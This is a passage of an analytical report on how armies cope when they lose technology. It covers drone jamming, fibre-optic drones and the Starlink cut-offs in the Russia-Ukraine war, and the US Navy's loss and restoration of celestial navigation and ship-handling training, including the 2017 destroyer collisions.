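Gunners can hit a target without satellite coordinates if somebody watches where the shells land and corrects the aim. In a strike that BBC reporters saw in 2023, the observer was a Russian Orlan drone. This method works when satellite navigation is jammed, but a drone observer needs a working link. In Espreso's *Russia’s EW blocks Ukrainian recon* (2025), a volunteer with a Ukrainian battalion near Soledar said that Russian jamming cut links to Ukrainian drones in August 2025, which limited what the defenders could see during assaults.

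A human observer with a map, a compass and a field telephone would avoid both problems, but he would have to be close enough to see the target, well within reach of enemy drones. Public accounts of either army routinely working this way are hard to find, so the case for this fallback rests more on principle than on experience in this war.

Shooting at drones is the manual method that has clearly grown in importance. In an early attempt, the Ukrainian soldiers whom the BBC watched fired their rifles at the Orlan, which was too high to hit. The small attack drones that now dominate the front have to come close enough for a soldier to hit, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 100 metres in under four seconds.

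Both sides have adapted their infantry to this. Justin Bronk of RUSI, quoted by Forces News, says that Russian ground forces at every level combine jammers with modified infantry weapons and short-range air defences. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* describes Ukrainians shooting down drones, blocking them with armour, nets and earthworks, and attacking the Russian crews before launch. Guns have largely replaced jammers where jamming no longer works, but drone casualties are heavy. Kostiuk and colleagues attribute more than 70% of front-line casualties in 2025 to drones, up from less than 10% in 2022.

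### Keeping the drone flying

The other response to jamming is to change the drone. Engineers can do this in three main ways, some of which can be combined.

**Changing frequency.** A pilot can move to a frequency that the enemy isn't jamming, or use a stronger signal. In 2022 Ukrainian crews added amplifiers and remote antennas to commercial drones, which extended their range to about 10.5 kilometres. Russian and Ukrainian crews then learned to identify and jam the frequencies drones were using, so the advantage from a new frequency tends to be brief. Kostiuk and colleagues caution that tactical lessons about drones and electronic warfare can go out of date within weeks.

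**Fibre-optic drones.** A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, which carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back. The drone emits no radio signal, so an enemy can't jam it or locate it by radio, and it can fly along a trench or into a building without losing its connection. The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control. Early cables reached 5 to 15 kilometres. Russian ones now commonly reach 10 to 25, and some reports mention 50 or more.

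Some drones steer themselves over the last stretch to the target, once jamming has cut the pilot's link. Kostiuk and colleagues report that even simple aiming software raised hit rates in 2024 compared with purely manual control. They date drones that find their own targets to 2025, but most of the software in use is still limited to narrow tasks, such as tracking a target that a person has chosen.

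Fibre has had the clearest effect on the fighting. Ukraine experimented with it from 2022 but struggled to make enough, and Russia expanded production in late 2024. The Atlantic Council writes that Russian fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region increasingly unsustainable. Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. That August, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, conceded that Russia was ahead in both the number and the range of these drones (Euromaidan Press, 2025). His statement is more credible than most claims in this war because it goes against his own side's interest.

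The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US research group, counts fibre-optic drones among the weapons in a Russian campaign against Ukrainian supply routes. It assesses that the campaign probably enabled Russian advances towards Pokrovsk and later near Huliaipole. The campaign also used glide bombs and long-range strike drones, so the advances can't be attributed to fibre-optic drones alone.

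### Which answer has spread further

Fibre-optic drones have spread quickly but remain a minority. A Ukrainian officer quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) said they made up no more than 15% of all drones along the front, with large differences between sectors. The analyst Tatarigami's much higher figure of 60% can be consistent with this, because it covers only Russian first-person-view attack drones (FPVs) in certain key sectors.

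Russian claims point to a similar overall share. Alexey Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone developer, said in September 2025 that Russia was making more than 50,000 fibre-optic drones a month, or about 1,700 a day, according to RBC-Ukraine. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia now launches 10,000 FPVs a day, so about one in six would be fibre-optic. This is a rough check, because the two figures are from different dates and Chadayev had a product to promote.

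Ukraine is catching up in fibre-optic drones. Its Defence Ministry claims to have delivered nearly as many in under four months as in the whole of the previous year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). At that pace, the annual total would nearly triple. The ministry has also had to let contract prices rise with the cost of fibre. The cable protects drones from jammers but makes both armies more dependent on a material produced mainly in China.

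If at most 15% of drones fly on a cable, the great majority still use radio, and their operators usually counter jamming with new frequencies, stronger signals and some onboard guidance. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter argues that radio-controlled FPVs have had more effect on the war than fibre-optic ones because they are cheaper, more versatile and easier to replace. That is probably still true of the war as a whole, though not of the sectors where Russia has concentrated its fibre-optic drones. Jamming still works against many long-range drones, which fly too far for a cable.

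Field telephones and couriers keep units connected, but they don't replace the drones that find and hit targets. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council claims that FPV drones cause 60% of Russian losses. No comparable count exists for telephones or couriers, so a strict comparison isn't possible. Even if the drones' true share is a good deal lower, a Ukrainian battalion that kept its telephones and lost its drones could still receive orders and hold a trench, but it would have lost much of its ability to stop an attack.

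The opening weeks of the 2022 invasion are the best candidate for an operation run on manual methods, though a doubtful one. Mendenhall and colleagues credit Ukraine's performance under jamming to stricter control of its own transmissions, small units with authority to make decisions, and more secure radios from NATO countries. They don't mention runners. If Johnson is right, Russia also eased its jamming early, so Ukraine never had to fight for long without radio. Mikheychenko told Peterson that Russia had never managed to shut down the mobile phone network completely during the battles of Ilovaisk in 2014 and Debaltseve in 2015.

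Delegated authority may be the most useful manual fallback, and it requires no equipment. A platoon leader who is allowed to decide when to fire or withdraw needs fewer messages, so a slow telephone line or an occasional courier can be enough. Russian units below the battalion level depend more on orders from above, so losing the radio disrupts them more.

Since then Ukraine has become more dependent on its links. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that it couldn't keep up its present pace of operations without commercial satellite services. An army can lose its links to jamming, but a supplier can also switch them off, as Starlink did to Russian units in February 2026, according to CEPA, a US think tank.

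### Soviet stocks and old soldiers

Ukraine began the war with a stock of old TA-57 telephones, an advantage many armies lack. The phones cost Ukraine nothing to develop and work without software or a foreign supplier. But an army without such a stock could buy simple telephones and wire for far less than it spends on drones, so having the stock mainly saved Ukraine time.

Soviet training is a weaker explanation. A conscript who was 18 when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 was about 48 by the time of the full invasion. Men of that age have certainly served, and some may have taught younger soldiers how to lay a line, but the available accounts point to more recent experience. Mendenhall and colleagues say that Ukrainian forces learned to work under jamming in the eight years of fighting after 2014. Russia had jammed their radios at the start of that war, reportedly after disabling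 some of the radios with a hidden kill switch, and it used soldiers' smartphones to locate them. Antipov's platoon kept its telephone ready because its orders required it, and soldiers could see the reason for such orders every week.

Such practice is harder to copy than the equipment, and Ukraine has reasons to let it lapse. Viktor Taran, who heads a Ukrainian drone school, writes in *Radio frequencies become a new frontline in the Russian-Ukrainian war* (2025) that Ukraine has far fewer people to mobilise than Russia and is relying on technology to spare them. Signallers are among the people it would like to spare. In January 2026 the 61st Mechanized Brigade presented the Pliushch, a ground robot that sets up communication links at a distance, according to ArmyInform's *The Defense Forces Demonstrate the “Pliushch” UGV* (2026). Using the robot under fire may well save lives, but its operator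 steers it remotely, so he needs one working link to set up another. Each job the robot takes over also gives soldiers one less chance to practise doing it by hand.

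## When Starlink went dark, 2025 and 2026

Both armies in Ukraine came to rely on Starlink, a satellite internet service from the US company SpaceX. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown* explains that jammers have trouble with it because terminals point up at the satellites while jamming travels along the ground. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals by autumn 2025, and cites an estimate from earlier that year that Ukraine's forces were using up to 100,000.

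Starlink failed for everyone in July 2025, for Russian units in February 2026, and for many Ukrainian drones that October. These cut-offs come close to a natural experiment, because one service disappeared overnight while the soldiers and most of their weapons stayed the same. But the weather and the fighting changed in the same weeks, so the effects of losing Starlink are hard to isolate.

### The outage of July 2025

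Starlink went down worldwide on the evening of 24 July 2025. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) reports that service at the front returned between about 12:35 and 1:05 a.m., after some two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed a failure of the internal software that runs its core network. No enemy was involved, and because it was a common-mode failure, a spare terminal would not have helped.

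Ukrainian units kept flying their drones. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said they carried out combat missions without live video and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Most Ukrainian drones receive their commands by radio, so many pilots could probably still see and steer, but commanders and gunners elsewhere lost the live video. One artilleryman, whom Kuragina quotes, said a live drone feed lets his unit open fire within three to five minutes. Without it, gunners have to wait for someone to send them coordinates, and they shoot less accurately.

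A drone commander told Reuters that his unit had postponed several operations, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025). Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose OCHI system collects video from thousands of drone crews, said that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". That is hard to reconcile with Brovdi's account, and Dmitriev made the claim while arguing for local networks that don't need the internet.

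The first outage was a mild test because it lasted only two and a half hours at night, and a unit can put off many missions until morning with little harm. A second major outage followed within two months. Euromaidan Press' *Frontline without internet* reports that Ukrainian forces said it seriously complicated their operations. Neither outage lasted long enough to show whether the units could have worked without Starlink for a week.

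### How SpaceX cut off the Russian army

Russia's army lost the service for much longer. Reports date the cut-off to 1, 4 or 5 February 2026, because it happened in steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By 31 January | Terminals in Ukraine start losing their connection above a set speed, usually given as 90 km/h, which stops drones from using them |
| 1 February | Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, posts that the steps against Russian use seem to have worked |
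| 2 February | Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announces a list of approved terminals and says all others will lose service |
| Evening of 4 February | Russian terminals stop working along almost the whole front |
| 5 February | Fedorov announces that approved terminals work and Russian ones don't |

The best date for the loss of communications is the evening of 4 February. An officer of Ukraine's 12th Azov Brigade gave that date to Euromaidan Press, saying the terminals had turned into "bricks", and Kyiv Post also dates SpaceX's enforcement of the list to 4 February. Musk's post, which TechSpot reproduces, gives the earliest date, but that date fits only the speed limit. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, from the Polish research institute OSW, gives 5 February, the day of Fedorov's announcement.

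SpaceX never sold Starlink in Russia. Middlemen bought terminals in other countries and registered them to front men. Some Russian soldiers mounted terminals on horses. Command posts used terminals to watch live drone video and guide small assault groups from one position to the next.

In late 2025 Russian crews began mounting Starlink terminals on drones as well. The Molniya, a cheap plywood-and-foam drone, normally flies about 30 kilometres. With Starlink, Russian pilots could hit moving trucks up to 100 kilometres behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026).

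Ukraine could have asked for a block sooner, but it had many more unverified terminals than Russia did. Fedorov said in February 2024 that cutting off Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's drones, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026). The approved list largely solved this problem. Some Ukrainian users who were slow to register still lost service, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the whitelist are working*.

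### What Russian units fell back on

Kyiv Post quotes a Russian soldier saying, in a call that Ukrainian scouts intercepted, "All we've got left now are radios, cables and pigeons." Nobody has reported Russian troops using pigeons, but a Ukrainian signals specialist told The Insider's *No connection* that Russian soldiers in his sector had gone back to radios and wired field telephones. Others laid fibre-optic cable or set up chains of Wi-Fi antennas.

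All of these worked to some degree, but each had a drawback. Many of the radios were cheap Chinese models that need relay stations to reach beyond 10 to 15 kilometres. They were also easier to overhear. A Ukrainian deputy battalion commander told Post (2026), in *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’*, that Russian drone pilots now had to pass on information by radio and that he could intercept it.

Russia's own Yamal satellites offered internet access through a large dish. According to a complaint on a Russian pro-war channel, a soldier needs a code to aim the dish and the internet to look up the code. A Ukrainian expert told The Insider that the dishes often revealed the locations of company and battalion command posts.

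Losing a shared view of the battlefield may also have led to friendly fire. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Absence of Starlink in Russian army* (2026), a Ukrainian spokesman says Russian drone crews destroyed their own side's jamming posts because the units could no longer communicate reliably.

Russia's army never lost all its communications. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, notes that the army had kept its military radio networks and its cables behind the front, and expected inefficiency rather than a collapse of command. Starlink was never officially part of the army's communications, so there was no official reason to scrap the older equipment, but that equipment was poor. Russia had spent decades and hundreds of billions of roubles on a digital command system that still didn't fully work. The military analyst Ilya Abishev told Kitachayev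 (2026), in *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?*, that "Starlink would never have been necessary" if the older systems had been good enough.

### How much the fighting changed

The fall in combat engagements in early February is the most striking figure but the weakest evidence that losing Starlink reduced the fighting. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February, according to The Insider, but the terminals did not go dead until 4 February. The speed limit is an unlikely cause too, because it was already in force on 1 February and would have made little difference to men attacking on foot. The daily average for January and February was around 180, so the following week was close to normal, and the count would have fallen from 1 February's exceptional peak whether or not the terminals worked.

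*Russian Drone Attacks Drop 15% Due To Starlink Cutoff* (Low, 2026) reprints a Wall Street Journal article in which a Ukrainian military spokesman says drone attacks in the south fell by up to 15%. He also says the fall coincided with a change in the weather and a regrouping of Russian forces. Russia also seems to have switched to other weapons. The Institute for the Study of War reports fewer strikes by first-person-view drones around Zaporizhzhia after the cut-off, and more glide bombs. In Ukrinform's *Russian troops carry out more than 900 attacks in south in February*, the southern command's spokesman counts 908 Russian attacks in February and says strikes with various weapons became much more intense.

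Ukrainian strikes on drone depots are a competing explanation for the drop in drones. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, linked them to an 18% fall in Russia's use of first-person-view drones along the front in February, according to Gwara Media's *Ukrainian attacks reduce Russian FPV drone activity*. Some estimates are higher. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, says the block made Russian drone attacks near the front 20% to 40% less effective. A Ukrainian corps commander claims a cut of up to 40% in The Independent's *Musk blocking Russia’s drones from using Starlink*. These estimates could be consistent with the 15%, because effectiveness is not the same as the number of attacks, but they are harder to check.

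Russia's territorial gains also shrank. The Ukrainian mapping project DeepState credited Russia with 445 square kilometres in December, 245 in January and 126 in February, according to OSW's *Slowdown in Russia’s advances on the front. Day 1469 of the war* (2026). The average daily gain fell by 45% in January, from 14.4 to 7.9 square kilometres, while Russia still had Starlink. It fell by another 43% in February, to 4.5 square kilometres, when Russia was without Starlink for most of the month. Russia attacked almost as often in February as in January. OSW attributes the slowdown to bad weather and Ukrainian counterattacks.

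Those counterattacks are the best evidence that the shutdown had a large effect. One calculation from the Institute for the Study of War's data found that Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in the south-east in less than a week, though a cautious estimate was 49. NATO officials linked the success directly to the shutdown. President Volodymyr Zelensky did not, noting that the operation had begun a month before the Starlink decision. His account deserves weight, although he had a reason to credit his soldiers over Musk. The cut-off may well have helped an attack already under way, because Russian commanders respond more slowly when they can't see the battlefield.

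The slowdown of Telegram is the easiest alternative explanation to set aside. Many Russian units used the messaging app to share coordinates and warnings, but Russia's internet regulator didn't begin slowing it until 10 February, after the first reports of trouble, and officials then postponed the slowdown in the war zone. Losing Starlink did make Telegram harder to reach, but that was an effect of the cut-off.

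The clearest effect was on drones that were steered through Starlink. Rubikon, Russia's elite drone unit, had been publishing videos of strikes far behind the front. The Insider found none from after the start of February, and Ukrainian soldiers noticed that Molniya drones had disappeared from supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Rubikon might have stopped publishing for secrecy, but the soldiers' reports also suggest that the strikes stopped. Neither weather nor regrouping easily explains why this kind of attack in particular would stop.

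Accounts of the wider disruption vary. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, wrote on 5 February that Russian command had "collapsed". A soldier of the 13th Khartia Brigade told Euromaidan Press that he saw some loss of coordination but "nothing substantial as of now". Russian officials denied any effect on their drone units, and Russian pro-war bloggers called the denials stale public relations. The bloggers are more believable because they were criticising their own side.

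Russia's style of fighting may also have limited the damage. Post argues that Russia's scattered infantry assaults, in which it accepts very heavy losses, have little need for the internet, while Ukraine depends on the internet to coordinate units and keep soldiers alive.

### Russia's recovery

Russian forces relied mainly on traditional communications for several days, according to OSW. By 9 February, Beskrestnov was reporting mass deliveries of terminals for the Yamal and Express satellites. Artillery fire partly recovered too, but Ukrainian soldiers told Kyiv Post that it often hit positions the gunners had already mapped. Firing from a map still works against trenches but is much less useful against trucks.

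Long-range drones took longer to recover. In March the analyst Ivan Stupak estimated that Russia would need about three months, possibly more, to get a technical solution into wide use. A Ukrainian drone commander expected it to take about six. In June the Institute for the Study of War judged that Russia was still failing to adapt while under constant Ukrainian strikes, according to the Ukrainian news report *Потеря Starlink для россиян играет на руку Украине* from 24 Канал.

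By late September Russia had a working substitute for Starlink in some of these attacks. It uses mesh radios, which pass signals from drone to drone and so can carry a pilot's commands deep into Ukraine. On 29 September Russia released video of a jet-powered drone hitting a business centre in Kyiv. A second drone had circled nearly three kilometres above, relaying the signal and filming. The Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'* describes mesh radios as an effective but limited alternative to Starlink. One limitation is that the Kyiv strike took two drones, where one with a Starlink terminal would have been enough.

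Russia is also building its own low-orbit satellite network, Rassvet. According to Fakti.bg's *Satellite War*, Ukrainian military intelligence told Reuters in November that Russia was already using Rassvet to make its drones more accurate, but that the network could not yet cover Ukraine continuously. Russia plans 292 satellites by the end of 2027, according to Advanced Television's *Russia’s Starlink rival looks to 2027 access* (2026). The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung expects an adequate replacement for Starlink to take three to five years. That estimate may still prove right for cheap, fast internet in every trench, even though Russia can already steer some drones over Kyiv.

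Russia's deep strikes therefore came back only once it had other machines to guide them.

### Ukraine loses its own connection

In February an American engineer serving with a battalion of the Azov Corps warned in Euromaidan Press that Musk could switch off Ukraine's command system just as easily. Eight months later Ukraine lost part of its Starlink service. Its faster drones used Starshield accounts, which were exempt from the speed limit that Ukraine had requested as a measure against Russia. Starshield is a military version of Starlink that SpaceX provides mainly through Pentagon contracts.

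On the night of 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones began to lose their connection at speed. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a soldier recalls that his unit first blamed the weather, because its ordinary Starlink terminal still worked. The unit saved its drones and warned others not to launch. A commander from another unit said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones that night.

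Reports disagree about the new speed limit. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) describes a threshold of 160 km/h that dropped to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and then rose again. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports losses at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h on the first night and a rise in the limit to 160 km/h on 15 October. Western media, citing unnamed sources, said the White House was behind the restrictions. One Ukrainian specialist did not rule out a software fault, although the return of the limits in November makes a fault less likely.

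On the first day, recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71% below the previous month's average, according to Oko Gora, a project Kuragina cites that compiles public information. One day is a small sample, and some of the fall came from units that grounded their drones. The fall was still much larger than the drop of up to 15% in Russian drone attacks in February. The two figures measure different things, so they can't show exactly how much more Ukraine depended on Starlink, but they fit Post's view that Ukraine needed it more.

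Ukrainian crews had few manual options. They tested how fast a drone could fly before it lost its signal and then stayed below that speed, which made the drone easier for Russian gunners to hit. A battalion of the 59th Brigade told Militarnyi that it had always expected such a day and that some of its systems didn't need Starlink. It called the situation complex but under control.

SpaceX lifted the restrictions on 24 October. The 160 km/h limit returned over Russian-occupied areas in the first week of November, according to Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*, and on 12 November Zelensky said that it also covered the entire front line. Kuragina concludes that Ukraine has no full alternative to Starshield and would need years to build one. She considers a mix of communication channels and drones with more autonomy the most realistic option. Using more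 channels would reduce Ukraine's dependence on one company, and greater autonomy would reduce its dependence on any communication link, although it would still rely on machines.

### Losing an AI supplier

The evidence is too thin to say whether any military has had to return to manual work because it lost an AI supplier. The obvious case to check is the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models. A dispute, or even an order to stop using a product, doesn't show that anyone went back to doing the work by hand, because staff might keep the old model during a transition or switch to another company's. Convincing evidence would identify a task that people took over when the model was withdrawn and show how much slower or worse the work became.

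Starlink is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a military lost an AI model. Nobody sells a close substitute for Starlink, but several companies sell capable AI models, so the military would probably look for another model before it retrained its staff. Switching would be harder if the military had built its software around a single model, or if the staff who used to do the work had already left.

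## How the US Navy lost and rebuilt basic navigation

The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars because satellites did the job better. When it wanted the skill back, many of its younger officers had never learned it. The Navy lost the skill in peacetime through decisions about training hours that each looked reasonable, not because an enemy had jammed its satellites or a supplier had cut it off.

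In the same period, the Navy cut classroom training for new ship officers. In 2017, two of its destroyers collided with merchant ships, killing 17 sailors. The link between the cuts and the deaths is weaker than it first appears.

### Finding a position by the stars

At any moment, each star is directly above one point on the Earth, which a navigator can look up in an almanac. He uses a sextant, an instrument for measuring angles, to find how high the star is above the horizon. If the star is straight overhead, the ship is at that point. Every degree short of overhead puts the ship another 60 nautical miles away, so one star places the ship somewhere on a large circle. A second star gives a second circle, and the ship is at one of the two points where the circles cross. These are usually so far apart that the navigator knows which one is his. He also needs an accurate clock, because an error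 of four seconds can shift the result by a nautical mile.

A skilled celestial navigator can get within 1.5 miles of the true position, according to an instructor in the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation*, while satellite-based GPS is accurate to within feet. Another instructor, in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*, allows for an error of several miles. An error that size hardly matters in mid-ocean but could be fatal near a reef. Celestial navigation also fails under cloud, but it has the great advantage that an enemy can't jam it, because it needs no signal.

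### How the Navy dropped the subject and restored it

Students at the Naval Academy in Annapolis studied celestial navigation for more than a century. The Navy then gave it up in steps and brought it back in steps:

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The Academy cuts its required course and adds lessons on computer navigation |
| 2000 | The Navy's officer training programme at civilian universities drops the subject |
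| 2006 | The Navy ends the training across the fleet |
| 2011 | The Navy restores it for ships' navigators and their assistants |
| 2015 | The Academy brings back three hours of lessons |

Accounts disagree about when the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation. Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015), written for the Academy, gives 2006. TheBlaze's *There was a stir when the Naval Academy stopped teaching this old-school* (2015), citing a New York Times report from the time of the cut, says students still learned to use the sextant after 1998 but used a computer for the calculations. The Academy therefore probably dropped the full course in 1998 and the rest in 2006.

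The Navy made the cut mainly to give young officers time to learn the Voyage Management System, which combines GPS, radar and other sensors on an electronic chart. "We don't have infinite training time available," Rear Admiral Michael White, then head of the Navy's training, said in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*. By 2015 the electronic systems had become easier to learn, which left time for older subjects. The Navy had also begun to worry about jamming and cyberattacks. Another reason, White said, was that officers who understand the fundamentals are less likely to follow a screen blindly.

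The Academy restored much less than it had cut. Ocean Navigator reported that the Academy's three hours covered theory but not how to use a sextant, although some students practised on training boats in summer. The Navy's school for ship officers in Newport, Rhode Island, gave navigators 26 hours, including sextant practice.

The Naval Academy had kept its sextants but needed help teaching celestial navigation, so it got materials from an instructor at the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. A retired Navy captain had set up a foundation in the 1980s to preserve the skill, but it closed in 2002. He told the Los Angeles Times that "the old celestial navigators all passed away."

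### Ship officers learn from software

Until 2003, new surface warfare officers, who drive and help run ships, spent six months in classrooms and simulators before joining their first crew. The Navy then began sending them straight to their ships to learn from educational software and colleagues. *Navy Re-Engineers Surface Warfare Training* (2003) presented this as an apprenticeship, with a three-week course ashore once an officer had qualified to run the bridge.

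Replacing the classes officers took before their first sea assignment saved about $50 million a year, according to *Navy Readiness* (2019), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The report also found that the Navy had no measure of how this affected officers' performance. CIMSEC's *Circles in Surface Warfare Training* lists other motives, including getting officers to the fleet faster and wanting to look innovative, and judges the replacement a failure. The Navy brought the classes back in late 2010. By 2017 the introductory course lasted nine weeks, with 113 hours on ship driving.

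### The collisions of 2017

Early on 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald was crossing busy shipping routes near Tokyo Bay in good visibility. Twenty-two minutes before the collision, the officer of the deck, who directs the ship for the captain, saw two ships on radar about 12 miles away. International rules required her to keep clear of them. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, she did not act early enough. The captain had also ordered her to call him about any ship due to pass within three miles, and she didn't.

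A junior colleague suggested slowing down, but the Fitzgerald's officer of the deck disagreed. Eight minutes before the collision, the ship turned 10 degrees to the right, for reasons investigators couldn't establish. The turn put it on course to hit the container ship ACX Crystal, in a collision that killed seven sailors. Without the turn, the Fitzgerald would have crossed about 1,000 yards ahead of the container ship.

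Two months later, on 21 August, the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain thought they had lost steering in the Singapore Strait. While they tried to regain control, the ship swung left into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

The McCain's steering was already in a fallback mode, "backup manual mode", which let one station on the bridge take control from another without the crew intending it. The crew didn't understand how this mode worked.

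Neither investigation blamed a crew for not knowing where its ship was, so a sextant would not have helped. Groundings are better evidence for the value of old navigation skills. In 2013 the minesweeper USS Guardian hit a reef in the Philippines that its digital chart showed in the wrong place. An article written for the U.S. Naval Institute before the Fitzgerald collision blames the grounding on too much faith in the electronic chart. Even there, the remedy was to check the chart against other sources, which need not include the stars.

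### Training, fatigue and confusing controls

The investigators blamed several things at once:

| | USS Fitzgerald | USS John S. McCain |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and training | The bridge team did not apply the collision rules, and radar operators stayed on a cluttered display when a second radar showed the nearby ships | Nobody on the bridge had proper training for a steering failure |
| Fatigue | The officer of the deck had been up since 4 a.m. the previous day, apart from a nap of about an hour | The NTSB found that fatigue played a part |
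| Workload and oversight | A packed schedule left little time for rest, and the Navy's oversight was ineffective | Poor Navy oversight led to weak training and procedures |
| Controls and procedures | No faulty equipment played a part | The touch screens made errors more likely, and written instructions didn't explain how to transfer control |

The McCain's controls would have been a problem even for well-trained sailors. PassageMaker, a boating magazine, lists the touch-screen design among the NTSB's findings. Some sailors on watch had also come from another ship with "significantly different" steering controls, according to the Singaporean report described in Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. In 2019 the Navy announced it would put mechanical controls back on its destroyers, Professional Mariner reported.

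Lack of training was still a large part of the McCain case. The U.S. Navy's investigation found that even the captain and his deputy hadn't been properly trained to use the console during a steering failure. But six months of general seamanship classes probably wouldn't have taught them how. They needed practice on their own ship's equipment and correct instructions for it.

The 2003 cut is a more plausible cause of the Fitzgerald's mistakes, though still an indirect one. By 2017, the Navy had been running introductory classes again for almost seven years, so its newest officers had attended them. Officers who had started with the software were 7 to 14 years into their careers, and some were supervising the new ones. They could have passed on weak habits, but that would be hard to prove. Lack of recent practice is easier to document, because the Fitzgerald had spent most of 2016 in a shipyard.

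Fatigue makes it even harder to isolate the effect of training. The NTSB concluded that several people on watch were probably acutely tired and that this affected how well they recognised and responded to the other ship. A well-trained officer who has slept for only an hour may also miss a ship on radar. But the ACX Crystal's second officer, who held the international qualifications for his job and had a nine-hour rest period before the accident, also did too little to avoid the collision.

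### The 2018 check

The Navy next tested whether officers on other ships had the same weaknesses. From January to March 2018, inspectors from outside each officer's chain of command put 164 randomly chosen officers through a simulator exercise. All were on their first assignment at sea and had already qualified as officers of the deck.

| Result | Officers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No concerns | 27 | 16% |
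| Some concerns | 108 | 66% |
| Significant concerns | 29 | 18% |

Navy Times' *Troubling US Navy review finds widespread shortfalls in basic seamanship* (2018) reports that the officers knew the collision rules well but had trouble applying them, especially in poor visibility. They also struggled with radar. Most avoided close encounters, but those who got into one often couldn't take immediate action to escape. The Fitzgerald's crew had made similar mistakes, but these officers made theirs in a simulator, presumably not after a 20-hour day, so fatigue alone is unlikely to explain the weaknesses.

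Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who commanded the Navy's surface forces in the Pacific, called the results sobering but said they formed a bell curve, as he had expected. The average officer could still have been too weak to run a bridge, because a bell curve only compares the officers with one another. Officials at the Navy's training school told GAO that the 29 officers at the bottom probably shouldn't have been qualified, because they had broken fundamental rules.

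Brown's point about the sample was stronger. He said in The Washington Times (2018) that commanders tried to send their most experienced officers, but the Navy refused because it wanted to test the most junior qualified ones. The results therefore don't represent all of the Navy's ship drivers. They also can't show that skills had declined since 2003, because the Navy had not tested officers this way before.

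Practice seems to explain part of the difference between strong and weak officers. Cunha and Dearth (2019), in *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency*, found that officers with more days on deck and more special manoeuvres, such as anchoring, scored higher. This correlation may partly reflect captains giving good ship drivers more chances to drive. Practice was scarce, according to Cunha and Dearth, because the Navy had taken in more new officers than its ships had places for, so they competed for time on the bridge.

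Simulators can make up for some of this. The Navy gave the same check to 18 people who had just finished a trial version of a new ship-driving course. GAO reports that some who had no experience at sea did better than qualified officers with more than a year of it.

### Why rarely used skills go first

All 164 officers had a letter certifying them to run a bridge. Brown told the fleet to make sure there was "meaningful experience behind our qualification letters". Hollowing removes that kind of experience. In *A Historical Perspective on "Hollow Forces"* (2012), Feickert and Daggett of the Congressional Research Service describe a hollow force as one that looks ready for its mission but is short of people, equipment or maintenance, or is poorly trained. US officials used the term for the forces of the 1970s and again in the 1990s.

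The definition covers whole forces, but a single skill can also become hollow. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, most of the Coast Guard's sextants get more attention during annual property inventories than from officers on watch. An inspector who only counted the sextants would miss this lack of use.

A rarely used skill is easy to cut because the time spent teaching it is visible every year, while its benefit appears only when the machine fails. Celestial navigation took up hours that the Academy could spend teaching a system its graduates would use every day, and those hours seemed harder to justify as GPS became more reliable. Retiring equipment to pay for new machines follows a similar logic, but the loss of equipment is easier to see than the loss of a skill.

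The damage from a training cut also takes years to show. When the Navy ended fleet training in 2006, it still had officers who could use a sextant, but they then left or were promoted, and their replacements had never learned. An official who cuts such a course will probably have moved to another job before anyone notices a problem. The effect of the 2003 change was even harder to judge because the Navy didn't measure it. The Navy could report saving $50 million a year, but it had no figure for the loss of skill.

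At that rate, the software training saved roughly $350 million over seven years. The Navy later planned to spend about $467 million through 2025 on new simulators, buildings and courses. The new programme does much more than replace the old classes, so only part of this spending makes up for the 2003 cut, but that part means the earlier saving was smaller than it looked.

### How individual skills decay

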